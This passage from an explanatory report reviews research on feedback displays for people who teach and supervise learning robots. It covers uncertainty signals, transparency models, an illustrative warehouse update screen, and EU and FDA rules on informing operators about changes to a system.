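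Suppose five networks propose angles of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for one joint. The standard deviation is about 0.06, so the robot counts as confident. If they propose 0.2, 0.7, 0.9, 1.4 and 1.8, the average is still 1.0 but the standard deviation is about 0.55, so the wristband squeezes.

The signal measures only how much the networks agree, and they may all make the same mistake because they learn from the same corrections. If every bag in training had its seam on the left, five networks might agree on the left side of a bag whose seam is on the right. A teacher who waits for the wristband's signal would then miss the error. Averaging the networks' proposals can also mislead the teacher. If half the networks propose one chair leg and half propose another, the displayed target may lie between the two, where there is nothing to pick up.

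Running several networks takes little compute when they are small. Training several full copies of the large vision-language-action models that now control many robots would take much more, so a developer would probably need another way to estimate uncertainty.

### What suits sight, touch and sound

Habibian and colleagues recommend choosing a channel that suits the information it carries. A planned path is continuous and has a shape, so the teacher needs to see it. A signal that the robot is currently unsure is short and occasional, so touch or sound can deliver it while the teacher is looking elsewhere.

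| Channel | What it suits | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Paths, pictures and detailed text | The teacher has to look away from the robot, and a flat picture can hide errors in depth. |
| Augmented-reality headset, lights or projection | Paths and targets shown where they apply | Headsets can be heavy, and lights carry little detail. |
| Touch | Alerts, and how hard the robot will push | It suits only simple messages. |
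| Sound and speech | Alerts from any direction, and reasons in words | Long explanations are harder to use, and tone can suggest an emotion nobody intended. |

A more immersive display doesn't necessarily help people judge a robot's movements more accurately. In a 2020 study by Diehl and colleagues, which the review describes, people judged whether simulated robot movements were correct, viewing them on a screen or in augmented reality. They made mistakes equally often with both, though they preferred augmented reality and found it more natural.

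Combining channels can help or hurt. The review reports that teams using Mullen's headset and wristband together outperformed teams using either alone. In a navigation study, giving people the same information by sight, sound and touch worked better than sight alone, the best single channel. Other studies found that badly combined signals confused people and reduced their trust, and that denser information made people more aware of the situation but took more mental effort. A teacher is already using her hands and eyes to guide the robot, so she may have little attention left for a third or fourth signal.

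### Teaching a robot to assemble a chair

Habibian and colleagues tested some of these ideas with 12 people, who taught a Franka Emika robot arm to put the legs on a simple wooden chair. The robot had already learned a little from a few expert examples, but it picked up legs in the wrong places and inserted them badly. People stopped it whenever they liked and moved the arm to the right position. The robot added each correction to its data and retrained during the task.

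Everyone taught the robot under three conditions, in varying order:

- **No display:** people had only the robot's movements to go by.
- **Screen:** a monitor showed a simulated robot and marked each position it was heading for with a sphere, green if it was confident and red if it was unsure.
- **Headset and wristband:** a headset showed the same positions in the real workspace, and an inflatable band squeezed the wearer's wrist as the robot approached a position it was unsure about.

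The researchers checked whether each correction was for the chair leg the robot was working on. People misread the robot in 35% of trials with no display, and in none with either display. One person with no display, for instance, "corrected" a robot that was reaching for the left-most leg by moving it to the right-most.

The robots also learned better. After teaching, the arm's positions were closest to the real chair parts with the headset and wristband, next closest with the screen, and furthest with no display. All three differences were statistically significant. The two displays conveyed the same information, so how it was presented apparently mattered too. The experiment can't show whether the headset or the wristband was responsible, because nobody used one without the other.

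People's impressions didn't fully match these results. With the screen, they trusted the robot more and thought it learned more easily than with no display. The headset and wristband made no significant difference to either impression, even though the robot taught with them ended up the most accurate. The screen was also the most popular overall, though some people complained that it made them look away from the robot. Others found the headset heavy and uncomfortable.

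Habibian and colleagues call their measure of matching corrections "correct prediction", but it is narrower than the name suggests. Both displays marked where the robot was going next, so people could read off the answer. A perfect score shows that they understood and used the display, but not that they could have predicted, with the display off, which leg the robot would insert badly on the next chair.

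### Feedback and teaching efficiency

An earlier paper looked more closely at which demonstrations people choose to give. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, define a teacher's efficacy as the share of the required situations that the robot can handle after the lesson:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{|\mathfrak{R} \cap \mathfrak{B}|}{|\mathfrak{B}|}$$

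Here $\mathfrak{B}$ is everything the robot should be able to do and $\mathfrak{R}$ is everything it can do. Efficiency is efficacy divided by the number of demonstrations. If a robot can remove 80 of the 100 plants in a tray after five demonstrations, the teacher's efficacy is 80% and her efficiency is 16%.

Teaching becomes less efficient when a demonstration is wrong or adds almost nothing to what the robot can already do. Sena and Howard attribute redundant demonstrations to teachers who underestimate what the robot has learned from earlier ones. They suppose that a teacher who stops while the robot still can't handle some situations has overestimated what it has learned.

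In the first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics guided a small robot arm through a flat maze to teach it to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting area. With no feedback, the median efficiency was 7.6%. When a picture after each demonstration showed the robot's predicted paths, green for success and red for failure, the median rose to 13.4%. Adding rules about where to demonstrate next raised it only to 14.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. Only seven people taught the robot reasonably well without feedback, but everyone came close to the maximum efficacy with the picture. The paper doesn't mention varying the order of the conditions, so practice may explain part of this improvement.

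The second experiment used the robot's own movements as feedback, because nobody can draw every path for a more complicated job. Thirty-six workers at a plant nursery, in four groups of nine, taught a Sawyer arm to pick plants out of a tray of 100 and drop them in a bin. Each person taught the robot from scratch three times, for up to 15 minutes each time.

| What the robot did during the lesson | Mean efficiency | Redundant demonstrations | Plants it still couldn't handle |
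|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
| Repeated the plant just demonstrated | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
| Tried the four corner plants and the centre one | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |
| Tried plants the teacher chose | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |

The group that saw the five test plants was about 1.7 times as efficient as the other groups on average. (The paper reports a 169% improvement, but 169% is the ratio, and the gain is about 68%.) Repeating the same plant gave no clue about the rest of the tray, but nobody in that group demonstrated the wrong plant by mistake, while each of the other groups made three or four such errors. People who chose their own tests did little better than those who saw none, which suggests that beginners don't know where to test a robot.

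The counts in the last column suggest that robots in the most efficient group still couldn't handle about 31% of the plants, compared with about 18% for robots whose teachers had no feedback. These percentages assume that the counts add up all 27 lessons in each group, as seems likely. Teachers tend to score higher on efficiency if they stop early, because the first demonstrations usually teach the most. A teacher whose robot handles 60 plants after two demonstrations scores 30%, while one whose robot handles 96 after eight scores 12%.

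Time probably explains part of the gap. The robot took about 25 seconds per plant, so five tests after every demonstration took about two minutes, and a 15-minute lesson allowed at most seven demonstrations. Sena and Howard suggest that people either ran out of time or thought the robot had learned enough. If they stopped because they thought it had learned enough, the feedback had improved their choice of demonstrations but left them overconfident about the whole tray. A developer could save time by running the tests in simulation, or by testing only after every few demonstrations.

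### Better teaching and better prediction

Habibian and colleagues argue that feedback lets the teacher form a more accurate mental model, which often leads to better teaching. Sena and Howard explain their results similarly, but they inferred what teachers believed from how the teachers taught, and never asked them to predict what the robot would do.

A person can teach better without understanding the robot any better. In the maze, someone could give the next demonstration wherever the picture was red. A teacher can train a robot well by giving a demonstration whenever her wristband squeezes, but if she later works beside that robot without the wristband, she may not know which parcels it will drop. Someone can also know exactly where a robot fails and still be too clumsy to show it the right movement.

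To separate the two, researchers could give teachers a prediction test after the lesson, with the display switched off. The study with the cup and the shelf comes closest to this, because people's ratings of what the robot had learned could be right or wrong. The review also describes a 2023 study by Kenny and colleagues in which people guessed more accurately what a robot would do next after watching short videos of how well it performed each of several named behaviours.

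Teachers may also misunderstand how a robot learns, and showing them what it has learned may not correct this. They might still give rewards as encouragement, for example. Beierling and colleagues propose explaining only the parts of the learning process that a teacher has missed or got wrong. To find these, they first asked experts to explain one learning algorithm for lay people, and got nine usable answers. Lay readers found unfamiliar ideas in nearly all of them. The researchers then mapped the concepts that several experts had mentioned, so that they could compare the map with what users believed before, during and after teaching a robot.

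None of this evidence covers much time. The people who taught the robot about cups answered 12 questions per condition, and the nursery workers had three lessons of at most 15 minutes. *Quantifying Demonstration Quality for Robot Learning and Generalization* had 27 people teach a PR2 robot to press a button in two sessions on different days, but it concerns the quality of their demonstrations, not their understanding of the robot. The robot in the chair experiment returned to its initial training before each condition, and the nursery robot also started each lesson afresh. Those teachers never worked with a robot that had kept learning since they last saw it, so the experiments don't show whether feedback would help someone notice that their beliefs about the robot were out of date.

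## Displays for operators who supervise a learning system

A teacher sees how the robot responds to her lessons, but a supervisor may start a shift with a robot that learned something overnight from a fleet in another city. Because she didn't teach the robot, she may not know where to look for changes. She finds out about them from a display, a colleague or the robot's mistakes.

Most research on displays for supervisors is about systems that don't change. This research is still the best place to start, because a learning robot's operator also needs to know what the robot is doing now.

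### Three levels of transparency

Many designers use the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, or SAT. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, explain that it builds on an older account of how people keep track of a situation. People notice what is around them, work out what it means, and project what will happen next. The model lists what a system should show to support each step:

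- **Level 1:** what the system is doing, including its current state, goals and plans.
- **Level 2:** why it is doing this, including the constraints it has taken into account.
- **Level 3:** what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain these projections are.

For the hospital delivery robot described earlier, level 1 might read "taking linen to the second floor by the main lift". Level 2 would add that the robot can't take a trolley in the service lift, and level 3 that it should arrive in 9 minutes.

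Chen and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated robot mule that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants watched a virtual landscape for threats while monitoring the robot through a display. Each person used four versions of the display. The first showed level 1 information, such as the robot's location, goal and remaining resources. The second added the main reason for the robot's current action, the third added its predictions, and the fourth added its uncertainty.

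People understood the robot's reasons better with the third display than with the second, and they predicted its future state better than with either of the first two. They reported no extra workload. Showing uncertainty as well brought no further benefit. The improvements were modest, since the choice of display explained only about 6% of the variation in scores. The third display also contained the robot's own predictions, so, as in the chair experiment, people may have scored better mostly because they read the display.

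Other studies have found similar results. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments. Overall, transparency seemed to help people who supervised a system or judged its proposals, without adding to their workload. Nine of the experiments had a military setting and only one came from robotics, although several of the military ones involved uncrewed vehicles.

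*Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency greatly improved the accuracy of people working with automation and moderately improved their speed. Transparency also made them depend more on the automation. That helps when the automation is right, but an operator whose robot has just lost a capability needs to depend on it less.

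### What the model leaves out when the system learns

Level 3 projects how the current job will turn out, but it doesn't normally cover what the robot will be able to do next month. Level 2 gives the reasons for the current plan without comparing them with the reasons an earlier version would have had. A display could therefore provide all three levels and still leave a returning operator unaware that anything had changed.

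| Level | What the model covers | What a learning robot's operator also needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the robot is doing now | Whether it is still learning, what it learns from, and which version is running |
| 2 | Why it chose this action | Whether the version she knew would have acted differently |
| 3 | How this job will probably turn out | How its abilities are likely to change, and where they may stop improving |

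An operator who doesn't know what the robot learns from may unintentionally withhold useful feedback. Suppose the parcel robot learns only when someone presses a button to mark a failed attempt. A packer who picks up each dropped bag without pressing the button is doing her job well, but the robot doesn't learn from those failures.

The operator also needs some idea of how fast the robot will learn and how far it can improve. Otherwise she may give up on a robot that starts slowly, or treat every failure after its performance levels off as a new fault. Developers often can't predict the speed or the limits of learning, as the discussion of learning curves explains, but they can still show the robot's past results. Chen and colleagues cite Lee's 2012 proposal to include a simplified performance history in a system's display.

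The right amount of detail depends on how well the operator knows the robot, how reliable it is and how serious a mistake would be. With a fixed system, a display could gradually show less as the operator gains experience, at least where mistakes do little harm. This is riskier with a learning robot, because the operator's experience is with particular versions. A packer with two years' experience may know less about the latest version than a new colleague who trained on it. If the display has been hiding details because she is experienced, it should show them again after an update that affects her work.

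A robot that has already learned from other people may be very reliable, but its new operator hasn't seen the evidence, so she needs a detailed display at first.

### Showing a pilot what the aircraft has learned

*Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a display that includes what a system has learned. The display is for pilots of small aircraft that fly over cities, where tall buildings can make GPS positions unreliable. The aircraft also estimates its position with lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and an inertial unit, which tracks its movements. If one estimate disagrees with the others, the system may warn the pilot.

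The system never warns about errors in the normal range and always warns about errors large enough to threaten safety. Pilots may differ about whether errors at the two levels in between are worth an interruption. The system uses reinforcement learning to learn the pilot's preference for each sensor at each of these two levels. It receives a reward when the pilot accepts a warning and a penalty when the pilot rejects one.

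The display has a map showing the aircraft's position according to each sensor, and a vertical bar for each sensor. Each section of a bar represents a different size of error. In the basic design, a section is red if the system has learned to warn about errors of that size and green if it has learned not to. The full version also shows the learned scores, such as 0.95 for warning about smaller errors in the inertial unit. A pilot who sees green where they want a warning can tell that the system has learned the wrong preference before this causes a problem in flight.

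Ganeriwala and colleagues tested the system with a simulated pilot instead of real pilots. This program gave the system +1 for a decision that matched the program's preferences and −1 for one that didn't. They then raised the sensor error step by step to check what the system had learned, and ran it in the flight simulator X-Plane. They report that it learned when to warn and could switch sensors by itself.

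The pilot's preferences are less clear in the paper than that summary suggests. In the table of preferences, the pilot wants a warning about GPS errors at the lower of the two levels but not at the higher one, while in the description of the experiment, the scripted pilot wants warnings from the higher level upwards. The table also lists a preference for lidar warnings at both levels, but one of the example scores is −1.00 for lidar warnings about smaller errors, meaning the system has learned to avoid them. A real pilot could also find such scores confusing, since 0.95 looks like a probability but isn't one.

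The interface design also doesn't specify what should happen when another pilot takes over. If one pilot has taught the system not to mention small GPS errors, the next may take the lack of a warning to mean that GPS is working well. Ganeriwala and colleagues list adapting to different pilots as future work. The new pilot would need to know that the system had learned someone else's preferences and which warnings it would omit as a result.

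Before the simulations, the researchers used a mathematical model of the aircraft and pilot to look for unsafe combinations of events. They found that if the pilot didn't respond to a warning, the aircraft could keep using an unreliable sensor even though a reliable one was available. In the system they built, the aircraft switches sensors itself if the pilot hasn't answered within 5 seconds and the error is within a safety threshold. Notices about updates need a similar fallback, because operators will sometimes miss them. A parcel robot could set dark-taped boxes aside until the packer on shift confirms that she knows about the problem.

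### An illustrative display for a warehouse robot

The table below sketches a screen for the packer's station after Tuesday's update. It is an illustration with invented figures, not a tested design.

| Part of the display | What the packer sees |
|---|---|
| **Stopped working** | Boxes with dark tape. The robot now drops nearly all of them (moved 4 of 100 in tests, previously 98). Move these by hand. |
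| **Now works** | Shiny bags. The robot now moves nearly all of them (97 of 100, previously 2). You can leave these to it. |
| **Not sure yet** | Shiny bags over 5 kg. The robot moved 11 of 15. Stay close and be ready to step in. |
| **Expected next** | A fix for dark tape goes into testing next week. Keep moving these boxes by hand until this screen changes. |

Lost capabilities come first because the packer already relies on them. Boxes end up on the floor if she misses the first line, while missing the second only causes her some unnecessary work. The first two lines give the old result as well as the new one, which a description of the current version alone would leave out. Every line also includes an instruction, so she doesn't have to decide whether 11 out of 15 is good enough.

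The third line is there because 15 attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. A robot that moves 11 of 15 bags could have a true success rate anywhere from about 45 to 92%. A warning of this kind may not help much without the instruction beside it. Showing uncertainty added nothing in the robot mule experiment, and *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) found that information about a system's confidence in its advice didn't make people use the advice more accurately. Other studies have found benefits. Chen and colleagues describe one by Helldin in which information about a sensor's accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify more targets correctly, though they took longer and had a higher workload.

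The last line is the most likely to mislead. A packer in a hurry may remember "fix for dark tape" and forget "next week", so the line repeats the current instruction. If the developer has no good forecast, the line is better left blank.

The screen has room for only a few changes, so the developer still has to choose which ones to show, using one of the selection methods described earlier. The screen could link to the full list, which the technician will want even if the packer doesn't.

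### Before, during or after the shift

An operator can't read much while a robot is working quickly beside her. Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships*, argue that designers have focused too much on displays for use during a task. Their example is a military system that defends against small drones. It can sometimes act without asking, which confuses operators who don't know when it has the authority to do so. Those rules should be explained before an attack, when operators have more time to read.

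The paper proposes spreading the information over four phases: initial training, a briefing before each task, the task itself and a review afterwards. If operators learn the rules in training and the day's conditions in the briefing, the display can show less during the task. The paper describes an experiment to test this with six groups. One would get the extra information in every phase, one would get it in none, and each of the other four would miss it in a different phase. The paper reports no results. It also notes that researchers can't simply remove some of the information, because operators need it to do the task.

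The briefing is the natural place to explain how a learning robot has changed since the operator's last shift. During the shift, a short reminder when a dark-taped box comes down the belt would help her more than a list she read three hours earlier. In the review, she can then report anything that surprised her. Her reports might reveal changes that the developer's tests missed, because a packer sees kinds of parcel that nobody thought to test.

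The developer should tell operators about a lost capability as soon as tests confirm the loss, even during a shift, but improvements can usually wait until the next briefing.

If a policy changes every few minutes, the developer could notify operators only when the success rate for some kind of parcel crosses a level that affects what they should do. At the payments used in the Marvin game, leaving a bag to the robot pays off above 80%. But a rate that hovers around 80% would produce repeated, contradictory notices. The developer could prevent this with two thresholds, notifying the packer to start leaving bags to the robot when the rate rises to 85% and to stop when it falls to 75%. At 75%, she loses an average of only 1 cent per bag.

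Shift work causes another problem, because an operator may miss an update. Suppose the robot handles every box on Monday. Wednesday's version drops boxes with dark tape, and Friday's version fixes that but drops wet boxes. A packer who worked on Monday and comes back on Saturday would find Friday's notice confusing, since it describes the repair of a fault she has never heard of. She only needs to know about the wet boxes, while a colleague who last worked on Wednesday needs to know about both changes.

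Two people on the same shift can be out of date in different ways, so the display should compare the current robot with the version each operator last worked with, not with the previous version. This requires a record of who worked with which version, and the developer needs test results for all of those versions. It would also reduce reading. If the robot changes daily and each notice has five lines, a packer returning from two weeks' leave would otherwise have to read 70 lines, many of them about changes that later updates reversed. A shared screen can't be tailored to everyone, so a team might need individual briefings when shifts change. This approach appears to be untested.

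### When more information means more work

All this gives operators more to read, which can make their work harder. In an experiment reported in *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency* (Bond, Glenister and colleagues, 2021), 45 people played a game about catching fish with help from five drones. The game imitated the work of a coordinator on a US Navy patrol aircraft. Players gave spoken commands to two drones, while the other three reported on the fish without being commanded.

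Each player had one of three levels of transparency. If a drone couldn't drop its line, players at the low level saw only the message "Error". Those at the medium level also saw that the error concerned deployment, and those at the high level saw the cause as well, such as running out of a certain kind of bait.

Players with the high level of transparency reported significantly more workload than those with the low level, especially mental effort and time pressure. They didn't catch fish significantly more accurately or have better situation awareness. Bond and colleagues suggest providing a low level, or letting users choose, until there is more research.

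The way the information arrived probably caused much of the problem. The drones spoke in a constant stream of long messages, and players had to wait for a gap before giving a command. In the robot mule experiment, people saw the extra information as icons they could look at when they liked, and their workload didn't rise. Bond and colleagues also had only about 15 people at each level, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Players with the high level caught no wrong fish and used fewer of some resources, which suggests that the explanations helped somewhat. This is a good reason for a learning robot to avoid reading out a list of changes while someone is working, but it isn't a reason to withhold the list.

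*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested letting operators choose how much of a program's reasoning they see, with 73 students in one experiment and 88 in another. In each mission, a program that was right 80% of the time advised participants on which of two uncrewed vehicles to choose. The low level of transparency showed how much weight the program gave to speed, fuel use and avoiding detection. The high level also showed the program's score for each vehicle on each factor, so participants could look for mistakes. The researchers set the level in some missions, and participants chose it in others.

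Across the two experiments, participants chose the high level in 41% of missions. Choosing the level themselves didn't help them use the advice more accurately than having it fixed, and in the first experiment it raised their workload. The high level had little benefit even when it was fixed, so there was little to gain from choosing it. In the first experiment, people accepted 92% of the program's correct advice at the high level, compared with 88% at the low level, but were no better at rejecting its mistakes. When Tatasciore and colleagues combined this study with their earlier ones, the high level did improve accuracy and reduce workload.

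How people chose when to ask for more detail matters more for learning robots. In the first experiment, participants asked for it on missions they had rated as harder, which averaged 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty, compared with 3.9 for the others. Risk made almost no difference, as they asked for detail in 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones. About a sixth of participants never asked for it.

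Giving information only on request is a poor way to tell an operator that the robot has lost a capability. A packer who has watched the robot move hundreds of boxes with dark tape expects the next one to be easy, so she has no reason to ask whether the robot can still do it. The display therefore has to show her important losses whether or not she asks. She can safely choose how much other detail to see, such as the test results behind each line on the display or the reasons for the robot's current route.

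### What the law requires operators to be told

In the summer of 2026, the European Union amended both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, which covers most industrial robots, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus changed how the two laws fit together because applying both to the same machine could lead to overlaps, a reason quoted in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

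According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, and only a few provisions of the AI Act now apply to machinery that contains AI. The European Commission must instead write the relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these will apply from 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* argues that this leaves workers without equivalent protection in the meantime. Its hypothetical example is a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a person, with no warning to the driver and no record to show why.

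The Machinery Regulation already refers to machines with "self-evolving behaviour". In outline, the version adopted in 2023 says that such machines should, where relevant, give operators an understandable account of what they plan to do and why. This corresponds to the first two levels of the SAT model. It would help the packer follow the robot's next movement, but she might still not know that the robot has changed.

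The AI Act comes closer to requiring this. Its Article 13, as adopted in 2024, requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe any changes to the system and its performance that the provider planned in advance. These instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, which has to pass the information on to its staff. A warehouse robot no longer falls directly under this article, but a robot that counts as a medical device may. According to Mondaq, the duties begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in such products, and the Commission may limit some of them, including those in Article 13, where other EU law protects people equally well.

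Robots already on the market by then may be exempt from these duties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Act will cover an older high-risk system only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. It isn't obvious when a robot that learns a little every day has changed enough to be covered.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve certain future changes to a medical device in advance, under a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. The FDA's non-binding guidance also recommends telling users that the device has such a plan and that updates may affect how it performs. These are only outlines of the FDA's guidance, Article 13 and the Machinery Regulation, so anyone who has to follow them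 will need to check the current wording.

Both Article 13 and the FDA's plans focus on changes that the manufacturer intends. If similar rules applied to the parcel robot, the packer's employer could expect to be told that the robot would learn to handle shiny bags. Nobody planned for the robot to start dropping boxes with dark tape, so a description of planned changes wouldn't mention the drops.
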